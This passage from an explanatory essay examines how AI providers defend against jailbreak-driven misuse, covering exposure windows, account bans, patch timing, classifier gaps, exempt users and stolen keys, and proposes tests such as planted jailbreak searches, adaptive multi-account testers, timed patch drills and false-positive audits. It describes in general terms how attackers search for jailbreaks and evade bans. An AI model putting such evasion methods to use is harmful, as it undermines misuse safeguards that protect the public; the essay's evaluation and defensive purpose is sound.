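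The simulation assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt an attack. A well-publicised jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise not have tried, which would shrink the three-month margin. The developer could test this by doubling or tripling the number of simulated attempts after the release and checking whether one month is still short enough.

Finally, the safeguards have to stay on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict on the risk. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous customers to be attackers, so the gap may have caused little harm. But a calculation based on tests of the classifiers would have been wrong for all that traffic, however accurate the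 tests were. A provider therefore needs an automatic check that every route to the model, including those for its own staff, passes through the safeguards.

Some gaps are deliberate, because Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers. Its February report mentions a life sciences company that can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other exempt users. Anthropic vets them by hand and pays other companies to watch for keys stolen from exempt organisations. An attacker with a stolen key would not need to search for a jailbreak, and patching jailbreaks would not stop them, so the safety case has to count stolen keys as a separate route to harm.

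Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but it is still useful for finding which inputs matter. If the answer changes from safe to unsafe when bans add 30 days instead of 90, the developer needs to measure that figure carefully.

### Tests a provider should pass

A provider could replace many of these estimates with measurements by testing the whole system, with bans and patching in operation.

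**Planted searches** would show how quickly the provider stops an attack. Testers run several search programs from accounts that look like ordinary customers', without warning the staff who handle alarms. The provider records how many queries each program sends before it loses access and whether it finds a jailbreak first. If the provider stopped all of 30 planted searches, up to about 10% of similar searches could still succeed. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 tests without a failure.

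**Adaptive testers with many accounts** would show what happens when attackers know about the defences. They should have several weeks, a realistic budget and permission to use automated tools. They can't legally buy stolen keys, but the provider can simulate this by giving them established accounts. The provider should reward them for avoiding bans as well as for finding jailbreaks.

Anthropic's bounty programme is only a partial substitute. According to the February risk report, the programme pays up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak and has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. But participants use a separate, free version of the model and may attack it only with eight set questions. The programme therefore tests the classifiers, but not whether Anthropic would notice and ban the same people if they were customers.

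**Timed patch drills** would measure the exposure window, from when a tester first uses a planted jailbreak to when the jailbreak and its variants no longer work. The tester should report the jailbreak in some drills, and in others use it quietly and wait for the provider to notice. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising responses before release. To learn more from each rare jailbreak, they also suggest making several variants and giving each to a different tester, who tries to keep it working as the patches arrive.

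A drill also needs a deadline. In February, Anthropic said that its response time depends on how widely known a jailbreak is, how well it works, what a fix requires and how the fix would affect legitimate users. These are sensible reasons to respond to some jailbreaks faster than others, but without a target time for each kind, nobody can say whether a response was late.

**False-positive audits on specialists** would show how much the added security disrupts legitimate work. Biologists and security researchers would use the model for their normal work for a month while the provider recorded blocked queries, restricted accounts and the time taken to correct mistakes. If none of 300 specialists wrongly lost access, the true rate of wrongful restrictions would probably be below 1%.

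The audit should include people whose purpose is hard to judge. The National (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was banning accounts connected to biological research it found suspicious, partly because of the institution linked to a grant. The wording of a query can't settle such a case, and Anthropic has warned that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Outside experts should decide which restrictions were mistakes, because otherwise the provider would be judging its own decisions.

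All four tests have to use the same settings. Otherwise, a provider could pass the planted-search test with very strict thresholds and the specialist audit with lenient ones. No provider appears to have published a complete version of any of these tests, but some published work comes close.

| Test | Closest published evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Planted searches | Boundary Point Jailbreaking; Anthropic's automated attacks on its classifiers | Whether bans would have stopped the search |
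| Adaptive testers with many accounts | The two-month exercise by Brown and colleagues | A provider's real traffic and bans; automated jailbreak search |
| Timed patch drills | Training and release times from Anthropic and Sangfor | The time before anyone noticed the jailbreak |
| False-positive audits on specialists | Refusal rates on biology questions; totals of successful appeals | The share of specialists who wrongly lost access |

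Independent testers may soon be better placed to fill these gaps. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. They could plant searches and time the response without relying on the company's own figures. Anthropic also aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks across many users with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. Planted searches would be a good way to test whether it works.

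### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its safeguards weren't good enough for its next models. Its chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as making sure that safety measures keep up with development.

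The same essay announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, and some news reports conflate this delay with the release pause. According to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the training delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and no specific incident prompted it. The release pause has no fixed end date, and lifting it depends on better misuse classifiers.

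The pause suggests that Anthropic doesn't think bans and quick patches can make up for a classifier that is too weak. The company already had account enforcement, a bounty programme and a method for training patches in under an hour, yet it held back new models. This fits the exposure calculation. A weak classifier makes searches shorter and flags fewer of their queries, which slows bans. If it also misses harmful answers, the provider takes longer to learn that it needs a patch.

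The same level of protection can be adequate for one model and inadequate for the next. Suppose a new model would let attackers do ten times as much harm in each day of access. To keep the risk the same, the provider would have to cut the share of time the model is exposed from 5% to 0.5%. If attackers took 60 days to find each jailbreak, the provider would have to detect and patch it within about seven hours. If patches still took three days, each search would have to take almost 600 days. A stronger classifier may be the only practical way to reach 0.5%.

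The decision is weaker evidence about the models Anthropic has already released, because Amodei's statement concerns more capable ones. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the standard or the test results behind the decision. The classifiers may have let through too many attacks, blocked too many legitimate users, or both. In its Roadmap, Anthropic says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, so it may never be able to promise a particular exposure window. When it ends the pause, it could still publish how long its automated attacks take to beat the old and new classifiers, so that outsiders could see how much the pause had achieved.
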